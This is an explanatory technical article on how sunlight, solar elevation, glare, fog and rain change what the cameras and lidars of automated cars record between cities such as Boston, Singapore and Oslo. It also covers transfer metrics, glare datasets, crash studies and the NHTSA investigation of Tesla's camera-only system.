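# Climate, sun angle and vegetation as appearance shifts between driving regions

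## What a camera and a lidar record, and what changes between regions

To train an automated driving system, engineers drive sensor-equipped cars through a city and annotators label the objects in the recordings. A neural network learns from these labeled recordings to find lanes and road users and, in many recent designs, to plan the car's path. When the same network later drives in another region, its sensors record different sunlight, weather, trees and walls, as well as different roads and road users. The city where the recordings were made is the source city, and the city where engineers then test the network is the target city. Running the network in the target city without training it on local data is called zero-shot transfer.

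Much of the evidence on such transfers comes from one public dataset, *nuScenes*. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded its 1,000 twenty-second scenes in Boston and Singapore, using two cars with the same set of cameras, radars and one lidar. They note that the locations differ in vegetation, buildings, vehicles, road markings and the side of the road on which people drive. Telling which of these differences change only how a street looks, and which change how a car has to move through it, requires some knowledge of what the sensors measure.

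### The camera

A camera emits nothing. It collects light that left the sun, the sky or a lamp, struck a surface and bounced towards the lens. For a matte surface, the light that leaves is a product, taken separately at each wavelength λ:

C(λ) = S(λ) · ρ(λ)

Here S is the light that arrives and ρ (rho) is the reflectance, the share of that light the surface sends back. *Light and physics*, an online textbook chapter on imaging, stresses that because the two are multiplied, a shadow divides brightness by some factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount, and nobody can recover ρ from C without knowing S. Pale concrete in shade and dark asphalt in sun can therefore produce the same pixel value. The simple product does not hold for shiny surfaces. Glass and wet asphalt reflect much of the light near the mirror angle, so a glare patch appears from one position and vanishes from another.

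A camera sensor accumulates exposure, H = E · t, where E is the light power reaching each unit of sensor area and t is the time the shutter stays open. Nayar (2022), in *Image Sensing*, compares a pixel to a bucket that collects photons. Once the bucket is full, the pixel is saturated, and every brighter point in the scene is recorded at the same maximum value. A signal weaker than the sensor's own noise can't be distinguished from it. Dynamic range is the ratio between the strongest and the weakest light a pixel can measure, usually given in decibels (20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio). Nayar's rough figures are 4096:1, or 72 decibels, for a digital still camera and only 45:1, or 33 decibels, for digital video, where short exposures gather little light while the noise of reading out the pixel stays the same.

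The grey patches on the calibration chart Nayar describes reflect between 3.1% and 90% of the light, a ratio of 29:1, which is within even the video figure. If the dark patch lies in a shadow that cuts the light tenfold, the ratio becomes 290:1, and a camera limited to 45:1 must lose detail in either the dark patch or the bright one. Automatic exposure, which the nuScenes cameras used, determines which is lost. On a street, a short exposure keeps the detail in a bright façade but loses a shaded crossing in noise, while a long exposure records the crossing but saturates the façade.

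*High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reproduces frames from two older driving datasets, BDD100K and KITTI, in which direct sun has overexposed the picture or wiped out the detail of the road. High-dynamic-range imaging merges several exposures to capture a wider range of brightness, but that range is still limited. The engineering body IEEE (2025) has issued standard test methods for automotive cameras, including for dynamic range and flare. When estimating a regional effect, it is useful to separate changes within the sensor's range from changes that exceed it. A network can learn to interpret a darker or yellower street, but it cannot learn to detect a lane marking inside a saturated patch, because the image no longer contains the marking.

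### The lidar

A lidar supplies its own light. It emits short laser pulses, typically in the near infrared at wavelengths around 850 or 905 nanometres, and times each echo. Light travels the distance R to an object and back in 2R/c, where c is the speed of light, so the echo from an object 30 metres away arrives after about 0.2 microseconds. The lidar sweeps its beams around the car and repeats this measurement many thousands of times a second, producing a point cloud, which is a set of measured positions in three dimensions.

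Whether an echo is strong enough to count depends on the range equation. In simple form it is:

P ∝ ρ · exp(−2αR) / R²

P is the power that returns to the receiver. The reflectance ρ plays the same part as in the camera's equation, but only its value at the laser's wavelength matters, and that value can differ a good deal from what the eye would guess. R is the distance, and α (alpha) is the attenuation coefficient of the air, the rate per metre at which fog, rain or snow removes light from the beam. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021) derive this form of the equation from a fuller model of the pulse in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*. A one-way trip through uniform air leaves a fraction exp(−αR) of the light, and the pulse makes the trip twice, which puts the 2 in the exponent. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023)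 explains that the R² arises because the surface scatters light widely, and a receiver lens of fixed size catches a share that shrinks with the square of the distance. The outward trip adds no second factor of R² because the narrow beam usually lands whole on its target.

In clear air α is close to zero and the exponential is close to one, so a surface with a quarter of the reflectance drops below the detection threshold at half the distance. In less clear air α is higher, and the return loses a larger share of its power at long range, where it is already weakest. At α = 0.01 per metre, an object 50 metres away returns exp(−1), or 37%, of its clear-air power, while one at 100 metres returns 14%.

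As a car backs away from a wall in clear air, the wall stays equally bright in the camera image but fills fewer pixels. A camera therefore loses resolution with distance, while a lidar loses both resolution and signal.

The terms of the equation are also not fully independent. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), a study of time-of-flight sensors, treats both the target's reflectivity and the air's attenuation as changing with the fog. The equation also covers only light returned by the solid object, but droplets and snowflakes return light too, called backscatter. Hahner and colleagues add backscatter as a second term and show that, in thick enough fog, its peak can exceed the object's. The sensor then reports a point in empty air, closer than the real object. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes *Clear2Fog*, a pipeline that generates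 synthetic fog for training and still uses the same model.

Along with each point's position, a lidar stores an intensity, a number that represents the strength of the echo. Hahner and colleagues assume that intensity is proportional to received power. This is a working assumption because manufacturers seldom disclose how commercial sensors process the signal, so intensities from two lidar models should be compared with caution.

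A lidar records no point when a pulse returns no usable echo. *LiDARsim* (2020) found about 10% fewer points in real sweeps than in idealised simulations where every ray that hits a surface returns, and attributes the losses to reflectance, the angle at which the beam strikes, range and other factors. Some of the loss is random sensor noise, and some has a physical cause, for which *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (2022) gives glass as the standard example. In the range images that many networks take as input, a lost ray and a ray that went into open sky both appear as zero, so a glass shopfront can look like an empty gap between buildings.

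### Three kinds of shift on one street corner

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *An Empirical Study on Knowledge Transfer under Domain and Label Shifts* (2026), a paper on lidar, writes this as D_S ≠ D_T, meaning that the source and target data have different distributions. This definition covers almost any change, so it helps to divide shifts by what has changed in the street. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a driving-simulator benchmark, names visual, geometric and behavioural variations, and the same division works for cities.

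An appearance shift changes how a scene looks to the sensors while the road and its users stay the same. At a corner with a traffic light, a marked crossing and a parked van, this happens on a December afternoon after rain, when the sun stands low behind the traffic light and the wet asphalt glares. A geometric shift changes the shape of roads, lanes, junctions or objects. An example is the same corner in summer light, rebuilt with a tighter kerb, a cycle lane inside the parking bay and traffic keeping left. A behavioural shift changes how people move and respond. The corner has its original layout and summer light, but drivers edge into the crossing while pedestrians are still on it, and cyclists pass the van on either side. A single frame of this scene might be indistinguishable from one in the training set.

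An appearance shift, such as low sun on a stop sign, changes the model's input but not the correct label. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists changed environmental conditions among its causes. A behavioural shift, however, can change the correct answer. A pedestrian in the same pose at the kerb may wait in one city and step out in another, and a model will not learn that difference from more varied images of kerbs.

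Some changes fall on both sides of this division, though. A snowbank whitens the roadside and also narrows the road, and a leafy branch changes how a street looks and also hides a sign. Even purpose-built tests include cases that are hard to classify. Gerstenecker and colleagues discuss a wall that blocks the road among their behavioural cases, because the right response is to stop and wait, but in most versions the wall has a picture of a road printed on it, and several models steered by the picture. Some datasets do not attempt the separation. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), on detecting shifts in trajectory prediction, groups weather, time of day and city as environmental shift and treats motion behaviour separately. Its environmental test data include rain, sleet and snow, but also two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, where the junctions and drivers differ too. A drop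 in performance on such data is therefore weak evidence about the effect of weather alone.

A large shift in appearance between regions does not guarantee a large drop in driving performance. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared real road-test recordings across regions and across weeks, holding the software version fixed. The recordings differed visibly more between regions than between weeks, though a classifier could still tell the two weeks apart 53.4% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. The paper notes that such a shift need not change every performance measure by as much.

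### Scores, and how to read a drop

For tasks that label areas, the loss is usually measured with intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. If a model marks 100 grid cells as road, the true road also covers 100, and 80 cells are in both, the combined area is 120 cells and the IoU is 80/120, or 67%. Researchers use IoU mainly for bird's-eye-view segmentation, which labels the cells of a top-down grid around the car with classes such as road, lane marking and vehicle.

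Object detection is measured by precision, the share of a model's detections that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that it finds. Average precision summarises the trade-off between them for one class of object. In nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre lies within a threshold distance of the true centre on the ground. The mean average precision (mAP) averages over ten classes and four thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance rather than intersection over union (IoU) because a pedestrian's footprint is so small that a slight error in position reduces the overlap to zero.

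Their nuScenes detection score, NDS, gives mAP half the weight. The other half comes from five errors on the matched objects, in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing:

NDS = (5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

In the original tests, a lidar detector and a camera detector had nearly the same mAP, at 30.5% and 30.4%, but their NDS was 45.3% and 38.4%. The camera model placed objects less accurately and misjudged their speed by 1.55 metres per second, against 0.32 for the lidar model. NDS caps the velocity error at 1, which can hide losses in a transfer study. The camera model's velocity term had already fallen to zero, so its speed estimates could have become far worse in a new city without lowering its NDS further.

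For planning, L2 error is the distance in metres between the planned path and the path a human drove, usually averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds, though papers differ in how they average. *ExploreVLA* (2026) reports 0.44 metres under one common protocol and 0.77 under another for the same model, so L2 errors from two papers are comparable only if both used the same protocol. Even under a single protocol, *CodeWAM* (2026) notes, L2 error measures agreement with recorded motion, not the quality of driving. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that the recorded path is one driver's choice among several safe ones, and that replaying a recording never shows whether a model can recover from its own mistakes.

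Collision rate has two meanings. On recordings, it is the share of planned paths that would overlap another road user, who does not react to the plan. In a closed-loop test, where the model's steering determines what it encounters next, *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) defines it as the share of scenes in which the car hits something with its front or side.

A drop in performance can be measured only against an in-domain score, which is the model's score on unseen data from the conditions it trained in. The absolute drop is the difference between the in-domain score and the score in new conditions. The relative drop divides that difference by the in-domain score. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on a driving model, calculates it for paired routes as 100 · (new − in-domain) / in-domain, where "new" is the score in the new conditions. For error measures, worse performance means a higher score.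 In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, for example, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a planner called SparseDrive on only the Boston part of nuScenes and ran it in three districts of Singapore.

| Test area | L2 error (m) | Absolute rise (m) | Relative rise | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | – | – | 0.01% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 0.71 | 116% | 0.51% |
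| One-North | 1.06 | 0.45 | 74% | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.47 | 77% | 0.10% |

The collision rates show why both absolute and relative changes are needed. In Holland Village the rate rose by half a percentage point, which sounds small, or about fiftyfold, which sounds catastrophic. The Boston rate is so low that rounding alone could put the true multiple anywhere between 34 and 103. One-North and Queenstown have nearly equal L2 errors but very different collision rates, so which district looks harder can depend on the score used. The table doesn't separate the effect of tropical light and greenery from the effect of driving on the left. Singapore may also be harder to plan in, even for a locally trained model.

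An estimate for a new city can start with the terms of the two equations, taking sunlight first because it sets S. Fog and rain come next and act mainly through α. Snow needs separate treatment because it raises α while it falls and replaces the ρ of the surfaces it covers once it settles. Plants and building surfaces account for most of the rest of ρ. One can then compare the measured performance drops caused by appearance with those caused by road layout and behaviour, and decide which data to collect, what to test, and where or when the car should not drive.

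## Estimating the sunlight of a new city

An engineer can calculate the sun's path over a city exactly before anyone drives there. This gives the sun's height, how long it stays low, which streets point at it and how many working hours are dark. It does not give the performance a model loses in low sun, for which measurements are much more limited.

### The height of the sun

Solar elevation h, the angle of the sun above the horizon, follows from three other angles:

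sin h = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos H

Here φ is the latitude. The declination δ is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead on that date. It ranges from 23.44° north at the June solstice to 23.44° south (written −23.44°) at the December solstice. The hour angle H increases by 15° for every hour before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest. At solar noon, cos H is 1 and the formula simplifies to h = 90° − |φ − δ|. In Boston, at 42.36° north, the noon sun at the December solstice is therefore at 90° − (42.36° + 23.44°), or about 24°.

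We can find the length of the day by setting h to zero and solving for H. In Boston on the December solstice, this gives cos H = 0.395 and H = 66.7°, so the sun sets 66.7/15, or about 4.4 hours, after solar noon. Setting h to 15° instead gives H = 39.0°. The sun is above the horizon but below 15° when H is between those two values, in both the morning and the afternoon, so low sun makes up (66.7 − 39.0)/66.7, or 42%, of daylight.

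| December solstice | Singapore (1.35° N) | Boston (42.36° N) | Oslo (59.91° N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon elevation | 65° | 24° | 7° |
| Daylight | 11.9 h | 8.9 h | 5.5 h |
| Sun below 15° | 2.2 h (18%) | 3.7 h (42%) | 5.5 h (100%) |
| Twilight, each end of the day | 26 min | 37 min | 68 min |
| Darkness | 11.2 h | 13.9 h | 16.2 h |
| Noon shadow of a 1.7 m pedestrian | 0.8 m | 3.8 m | 14.6 m |

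In the table, daylight begins when the sun's centre crosses a flat horizon. In almanacs, it begins when the sun's edge first appears, with an allowance for the bending of light in the air. The almanac method adds about 20 minutes to Oslo's day and about one percentage point to the low-sun shares of Singapore and Boston. Twilight here means civil twilight, when the sun is between 0° and 6° below the horizon, and darkness means the sun is lower than that.

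By the June solstice, the low-sun share has fallen to 20% in Boston and 27% in Oslo, while Singapore's is still 18%. Recording in Boston in summer therefore captures about the same share of low sun as recording in Singapore at any time of year. Oslo gets about five hours of low sun a day in both June and December. In December those hours make up all of the daylight, but in June they fall before about 5:15 and after about 18:45 solar time, when traffic is thin.

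### Dark driving hours

The share of driving time that falls in the dark varies by region, but night itself looks much the same from city to city, apart from differences in street lamps. We can therefore learn little about the effect of latitude from the performance losses that researchers have measured between day and night on nuScenes and in simulators.

Estimating a new city's sunlight requires converting solar time to clock time, because few cities have solar noon at 12:00. On the December solstice, it comes at about 13:03 in Singapore, 11:42 in Boston and 12:15 in Oslo. A fleet that drives from 7:00 to 19:00 that day drives in no darkness in Singapore, where twilight has begun by 6:40 and the sun sets just after 19:00. In Boston it is dark from about 16:45, which is 19% of the shift. In Oslo it is dark until about 8:20 and again from soon after 16:00, for 35% of the shift. During the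 evening rush hour, the sun is low in Singapore but has already set in Boston, so a fleet manager who compared only the low-sun percentages would expect glare at the wrong time of day.

### When the sun enters the picture

A low sun matters most to a forward camera when the street points at it. The sun's azimuth A, its compass direction measured clockwise from north, comes from

cos A = (sin δ − sin h · sin φ) / (cos h · cos φ)

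with the result subtracted from 360° in the afternoon. Li, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *A novel method for predicting and mapping the presence of sun glare*, combined this with street directions in Cambridge, across the river from Boston. They took a rule from earlier work on human drivers: glare occurs when the sun lies within 25° of the car's heading, horizontally, and within 25° of the slope of the road, vertically, with nothing in between. A car climbing a 5° hill therefore meets glare from a sun as high as 30°.

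At 15:00 on 20 December, the sun over Cambridge is 10° above the horizon at an azimuth of 225° (southwest), so the rule flags every heading from 200° to 250°. In Li and colleagues' hourly table, glare is possible at every hour from 8:00 to 15:00 in December because even the noon sun stays below 25°. In June, glare is possible only at 6:00 and 7:00 for cars heading between northeast and east, and from 18:00 to 20:00 for cars heading between west and northwest.

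The same calculation for other cities shows how much the street grid matters. Over a year, the point of sunrise moves along the horizon by 47° in Singapore, 65° in Boston and 105° in Oslo. Singapore's low sun stays close to due east or due west, so a driver on a north–south street never has it ahead. In Oslo, drivers on streets running in almost any direction face a low sun at some time of year.

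Buildings and trees block much of this glare. Li and colleagues sampled Cambridge's streets every 40 metres, used a neural network to separate sky from everything else in Google Street View panoramas, and checked whether the sun's computed position fell on sky. At the eight places where they compared predictions with photographs, they predicted when an obstacle would hide the sun to within three minutes. Their maps show far less glare when obstructions are included. But only about 400 sites had panoramas from the leafless months, so they could map only the leafy season and not winter, when the sun is lowest. Buildings may have an even larger effect in Oslo. With the sun at 7°, a 15-metre façade casts a shadow almost 130 metres long, and many central streets get no direct sun in December, whatever their direction.

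A camera's field of view is also larger than the 25° rule allows for. The *Zenseact Open Dataset*, a European collection of driving data, used a front camera with a field of view 120° wide and 67° high. If such a camera is mounted level, the sun is in the picture whenever its elevation is under about 33° and its azimuth is within 60° of the car's heading. At the December solstice, the sun is that low for 42% of daylight in Singapore and all of it in Boston and Oslo. On cars with cameras on every side, one camera nearly always faces the sun, so a turn moves the sun from one camera's view to another's.

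### How low sun changes an image

The sun's disc saturates the pixels it falls on and usually a patch of sky around it. Light that bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens also causes lens flare, bright spots and streaks that can appear in parts of the image where the scene has nothing bright. Light that scatters in the lens, or on dust and smears in front of it, causes veiling glare, a pale haze over the whole image.

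Veiling glare reduces contrast because it adds the same amount of light to bright and dark areas. The brightest patch on Nayar's calibration chart reflects 29 times as much light as the darkest. If glare adds as much light as the brightest patch reflects, the ratio becomes (29 + 29)/(1 + 29), or less than 2:1. This can happen without saturating any pixels, and changing the exposure doesn't restore the ratio. Esfahani (2021) points out in *Robust Glare Detection* that the appearance of glare varies with the camera, shutter speed and exposure, so glare examples from one vehicle may be poor training data for another.

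A low sun can make traffic lights hard to read. A signal 5 metres up, seen by a camera at 1.5 metres, appears 4° above the horizontal from 50 metres away and 10° from 20 metres. If Oslo's midwinter noon sun is at the end of the street, the signal passes directly in front of it as the car approaches, and the camera has to pick out a small lamp in a dark housing against the brightest part of the sky. When the sun is behind the car, its light can reflect from the unlit lenses and make them look lit.

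Low sun also changes the balance of light in the street, even without glare. A level road receives direct sunlight in proportion to sin h, and a wall facing the sun in proportion to cos h. The wall-to-road ratio, cos h / sin h, is also the ratio of a shadow's length to the height of the object casting it. At noon in December, a sunlit façade in Oslo gets 8.6 times as much direct light per square metre as the road in front of it, while one in Singapore gets less than half as much as the road. An automatic exposure that suits the façade in Oslo leaves the road dark. A pedestrian's shadow there can also stretch across a lane, with a sharp edge that a network might misclassify as a kerb or a painted line.

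At noon in the tropics, the road is the brightest large surface, shadows are small and lie directly under cars and trees, and the sun is far above the camera's view. The sun also sets quickly. At the December solstice, it takes 66 minutes to drop from 15° to the horizon in Singapore, compared with 111 in Boston. A model trained mostly on such scenes gets few examples of long shadows, and the shadows in those examples point east or west.

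### Sunlight in the lidar's receiver

A lidar's detector can't tell a laser photon from a solar photon of the same wavelength. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) models the solar part as

Φ = E · A · cos θ

where E is the sunlight that gets through the receiver's colour filter, A is the area of the patch of surface that the detector looks at, and θ is the angle between the sun's direction and a line perpendicular to that surface. The patch sends back a share ρ of this light. With distance R, the patch grows as R², which cancels the 1/R² loss on the way to the lens. The sunlight on the detector is therefore the same from a wall at 20 metres as from an identical wall at 100, whereas the laser echo from the farther wall is 25 times weaker.

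A constant background would do little harm if it were perfectly steady, since the electronics could subtract it. Photons arrive at random, however, and a count that averages N fluctuates by about √N. If sunlight is the main source of noise, the signal-to-noise ratio in clear air goes as

(ρ / R²) / √(ρ · E · cos θ)

and the greatest usable range as (ρ / (E · cos θ))^¼. The fourth root makes the effect gentle. Twice the sunlight costs about 16% of the range.

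A low sun strikes the upright back of a van almost squarely, while a high sun strikes it at a glancing angle, so the cos θ term makes it less clear that sunny tropical cities are the hard ones for lidar. However, a low sun also loses more of its light in the atmosphere. The worst case for any lidar is probably having the sun's disc in the receiver's view, and the camera geometry above also determines when that happens.

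E depends strongly on the laser's wavelength. The two most common wavelengths are 905 and 1550 nanometres, which *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) attributes to eye safety and the need to suppress ambient light. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) adds 850 nanometres and places all three in windows of low solar irradiance, but the irradiance differs greatly between them. Sunlight at ground level weakens from the visible into the infrared, and at 1550 nanometres it carries roughly a third of the power per nanometre that it does at 905. The difference in photon counts is smaller because each photon at 1550 carries less energy, so there are about 60% as many solar photons as at 905. The safety rules also permit a stronger pulse at 1550.

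Most makers still choose 905 nm because, as *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains, cheap silicon detectors respond to it. Silicon does not respond at 1550 nm, so lidars at that wavelength need a more expensive detector material.

Water vapour absorbs much of the sunlight at 940 nanometres before it reaches the street, and silicon can still detect this wavelength, though less efficiently. Humid air over Singapore absorbs more than dry winter air, though a low sun partly makes up for the dryness because its light takes a longer path through the atmosphere. Temperature also matters because a diode laser's wavelength drifts as it warms. A lidar sold for both climates needs a filter wide enough for this drift, and a wider filter lets in more sunlight. For a new city, the useful figure from a manufacturer is the lidar's range on a dark target under a stated level of sunlight, at the temperatures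 expected there.

### Measured losses in glare

Measurements of camera performance under low sun are scarce. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) finds that datasets for difficult lighting mainly cover night, and it names only a few that cover sun glare.

The most direct of these concerns traffic signs. In *GLARE*, Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) took about 40 hours of dashboard video from around Orlando, Florida, and kept 18 minutes in which strong sunlight and a traffic sign appear together. This footage yielded 2,157 labelled images. They then trained seven detectors on LISA, an older American sign dataset without strong glare, on GLARE, and on both together, and tested all of them on held-out GLARE images. The score is mAP, which here counts a detection as correct if its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

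| Training images | Average of seven detectors | YOLOX | TOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA only | 34.7 | 17.0 | 57.4 |
| GLARE only | 59.2 | 51.5 | 63.5 |
| Both | 67.9 | 60.7 | 73.6 |

Only part of the 24.5-point gap between the first two rows can come from training without glare. The two datasets also differ in place, in cameras and by a decade in age, and part of LISA is in greyscale. For rare signs, some GLARE test frames come from the same videos as the training frames, which inflates the scores of the models trained on GLARE. Gray and colleagues do not report how the LISA-trained detectors score on glare-free images under the same protocol, so there is no in-domain score from which to measure a drop.

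The effect of glare varies too much between detectors for a single "glare penalty" to carry over from one model to another. Trained without glare images, YOLOX scores 17.0 and TOOD 57.4 on largely the same images. Switching to glare images for training raises TOOD's score by only six points and YOLOX's by more than 34. Adding LISA's ordinary images to GLARE improved every detector, so a team preparing for a low-sun city has good reason to add glare images to its ordinary ones rather than replace them.

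Photographing the same scene under different light removes differences of place and camera. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) does this to compare methods of glare reduction. Its test scene, "Tunnel", is photographed once under even light and again with a strong glare source. The paper treats the detections under even light as the truth and measures how well the boxes found under glare overlap them. This isolates the effect of glare, but the score measures agreement with the detector's own output under even light, including its mistakes.

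Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used a simulator to drive a car towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while varying cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's azimuth and elevation. Five detectors had to reach an average confidence of 0.75 while the car still had room to stop. The paper lists low sun and fog among the conditions that impaired detection most. However, the first round of 972 scenarios used only three sun elevations: −10°, which is night, 23° and 57°. It tested nothing between the horizon and 23°, the range in which Oslo's sun stays throughout the day in December. The low-sun finding from that round is therefore about darkness and isn't evidence about glare.

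*Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) provides the best public set of real recordings for this question. It gives the solar elevation for each of 100,000 separately chosen frames, collected over two years in 14 countries from northern Sweden to Italy by cars with the same sensor layout. Almost 20,000 of the frames were recorded at night. The paper breaks down detection results by distance and by object class, but not by solar elevation.

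### Crashes at dawn and dusk

Crash records cover real traffic but offer much less control. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones, mostly in California. It matched crashes on shared circumstances and compared their other features. The automated vehicles did better in most similar situations, but 5.25 times worse at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times worse in turns, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *Autonomous cars are safer in some conditions*.

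The figure of 5.25 comes from a case-control study, which starts from crashes and compares their make-up, so it does not show that automated cars are five times as dangerous at dusk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of human crashes and 18% of automated ones happen at dawn or dusk. The odds are 0.04/0.96 and 0.18/0.82, and their ratio is about 5.3. Automated cars could produce this result by crashing more per mile in that light or by doing more of their driving then. Distinguishing the two requires the miles each group drove in each light condition. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge in their supplement that the number of crashes per distance travelled is crucial to the comparison.

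Reporting is also uneven, because California requires companies that test automated cars to report even minor collisions, while many minor collisions between human drivers go unrecorded. This would distort the dusk figure only if the share of unrecorded collisions changes with the light, which is possible but hard to check.

The "dawn or dusk" category is also hard to use for regional estimates. It combines minutes of direct glare with the minutes before sunrise and after sunset, when no sun can shine into a lens, and it coincides with rush hour for part of the year. The result is a reason to examine those hours closely in any city, but it can't serve as a multiplier for Oslo.

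### The US investigation of Tesla

Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been examining crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla cars that were using the driver-assistance system sold as Full Self-Driving. The system relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

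NHTSA is investigating that software. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026, the agency moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a step that Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says typically comes before a recall. The document opening that analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents for review. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data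 may have led to under-reporting.

The latest published step is NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. The agency asks for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also asks how many training examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and test results for direct photon counting, a newer method that Tesla has presented as a remedy for glare.

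Nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a crash rate without the corresponding miles driven, and the public summaries don't separate glare from fog and dust. The summaries do document a kind of failure that accuracy scores don't measure, in which the detector loses a car in the glare and the system carries on without telling the driver. A team that moves a supervised system to a city with more low sun should test the warning as well as the detection.

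### From sun angles to an expected loss

None of these studies isolates the effect of latitude, and neither does a comparison of Boston with Singapore. Gray and colleagues worked in one city, and Vassilev and colleagues varied the sun's position over one simulated road. The closest available test would be to match Swedish and Italian frames from Zenseact on solar elevation, weather and road type, and see whether their scores still differ. If they did, something other than the sun's height would be responsible.

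Until someone does this, the practical route is to measure the loss by solar elevation in the source city and reweight it. Divide daylight into bands of elevation. If w is the share of driving time in a band and ℓ is the model's loss there, the expected change on moving is

Σ (w_target − w_source) · ℓ

summed over the bands. Take an invented model that loses 10 points of mAP with the sun under 15° and nothing otherwise. For daylight driving at the December solstice, a move from Singapore to Boston would cost it (0.42 − 0.18) × 10, or 2.4 points on average, and a move to Oslo 8.2. In June the move to Boston would cost about 0.2.

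Those are upper figures if ℓ comes from clear days, because northern winters are often cloudy. Local sunshine records give a correction for each month, and street directions and building heights give another. The weak point is ℓ, because the sum assumes that a model does equally badly at a given sun height in both cities, and a source city with little low sun provides few frames for measuring the loss. A team moving north from Singapore would have to drive Singapore's east–west roads in the last hour before sunset for weeks to get a usable estimate, and would still have no example of a low sun in the south.

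## Estimating the effect of fog, haze and rain

Airport weather records are the most useful for this estimate because they include visibility at least once an hour. From a few years of records, an engineer can count the hours per year below a given visibility, by month and time of day. These counts may not represent conditions on roads across the region, since the stations serve aircraft and usually stand on one flat field at the edge of the city.

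### Reading a visibility record

The World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility* defines daytime visibility as the greatest distance at which an observer can see and recognise a black object of suitable size against the horizon sky. Instruments measure a closely related quantity, the meteorological optical range, which is the distance a beam of light travels through air before it falls to 5% of its original strength. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* treats the two as roughly equal in most cases.

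RotatePilot's *San Francisco Intl, US* reproduces a raw report from San Francisco's airport with the codes "M1/4SM" and "FG", which mean visibility under a quarter of a mile (about 400 metres) in fog. The report was made at 12:13 UTC, before dawn in California. A forecast issued 52 minutes earlier had predicted more than six miles of visibility under broken cloud at 400 feet, so a dispatcher who relied on it would have sent cars into the fog. The report also gives a "runway visual range" of 800 to 1,000 feet. That figure depends partly on the brightness of the runway lights, so it doesn't belong in a count for road vehicles.

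The word "fog" in a station's records is a poor guide to visibility. According to the US Geological Survey, aviation uses it for visibility below 1 kilometre and shipping for anything below 10. Counting the hours when visibility was below several fixed distances, such as 1,000, 400, 200 and 100 metres, is safer than relying on the label. Fisk charts a record for Los Angeles airport by both hour and month, which is a good layout to copy. His criterion combines visibility with cloud-base height, though, so someone planning for cars would have to recount the hours using visibility alone.

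### San Francisco and Singapore

San Francisco's airport averages only 14 days a year on which visibility falls to a quarter of a mile or less, according to the Western Regional Climate Center's *Average Number of Days with Heavy Fog*. Despite the city's reputation for summer fog, twelve of those days come between November and February, and there are almost none from March to August. Sacramento, well inland, averages 34 days a year.

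Much of what people call fog in a San Francisco summer is stratus, a low layer of cloud. Stratus does not by itself reduce visibility at the water's surface, according to the Marine Exchange of the San Francisco Bay Region's *Weather in the San Francisco Bay* (2017). It does affect aircraft, and *SFO Marine Stratus Forecast System* (Clark, 2006) describes how it halves the airport's arrival capacity on a daily cycle. Winter fog is less common but typically much denser, according to the National Weather Service.

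The airport lies two metres above sea level, and the city has hills. When the cloud base is at 400 feet, or about 120 metres, the runway is clear but a street above that height is inside the cloud. For hilly districts, an engineer can therefore use the cloud-base column of the record to count the hours when the base was lower than the road. Satellite maps help to find such places. The USGS's *The Fog and Low Cloud Cover (FLCC) Map* shows average summer hours of fog and low cloud across the Bay Area, and GIS Resources' *New California Fog Maps Reveal Pictures for Planning* reports that the coastal town of Montara gets more than 14 a day. Because these hours include low cloud, they are an upper limit on fog at road level.

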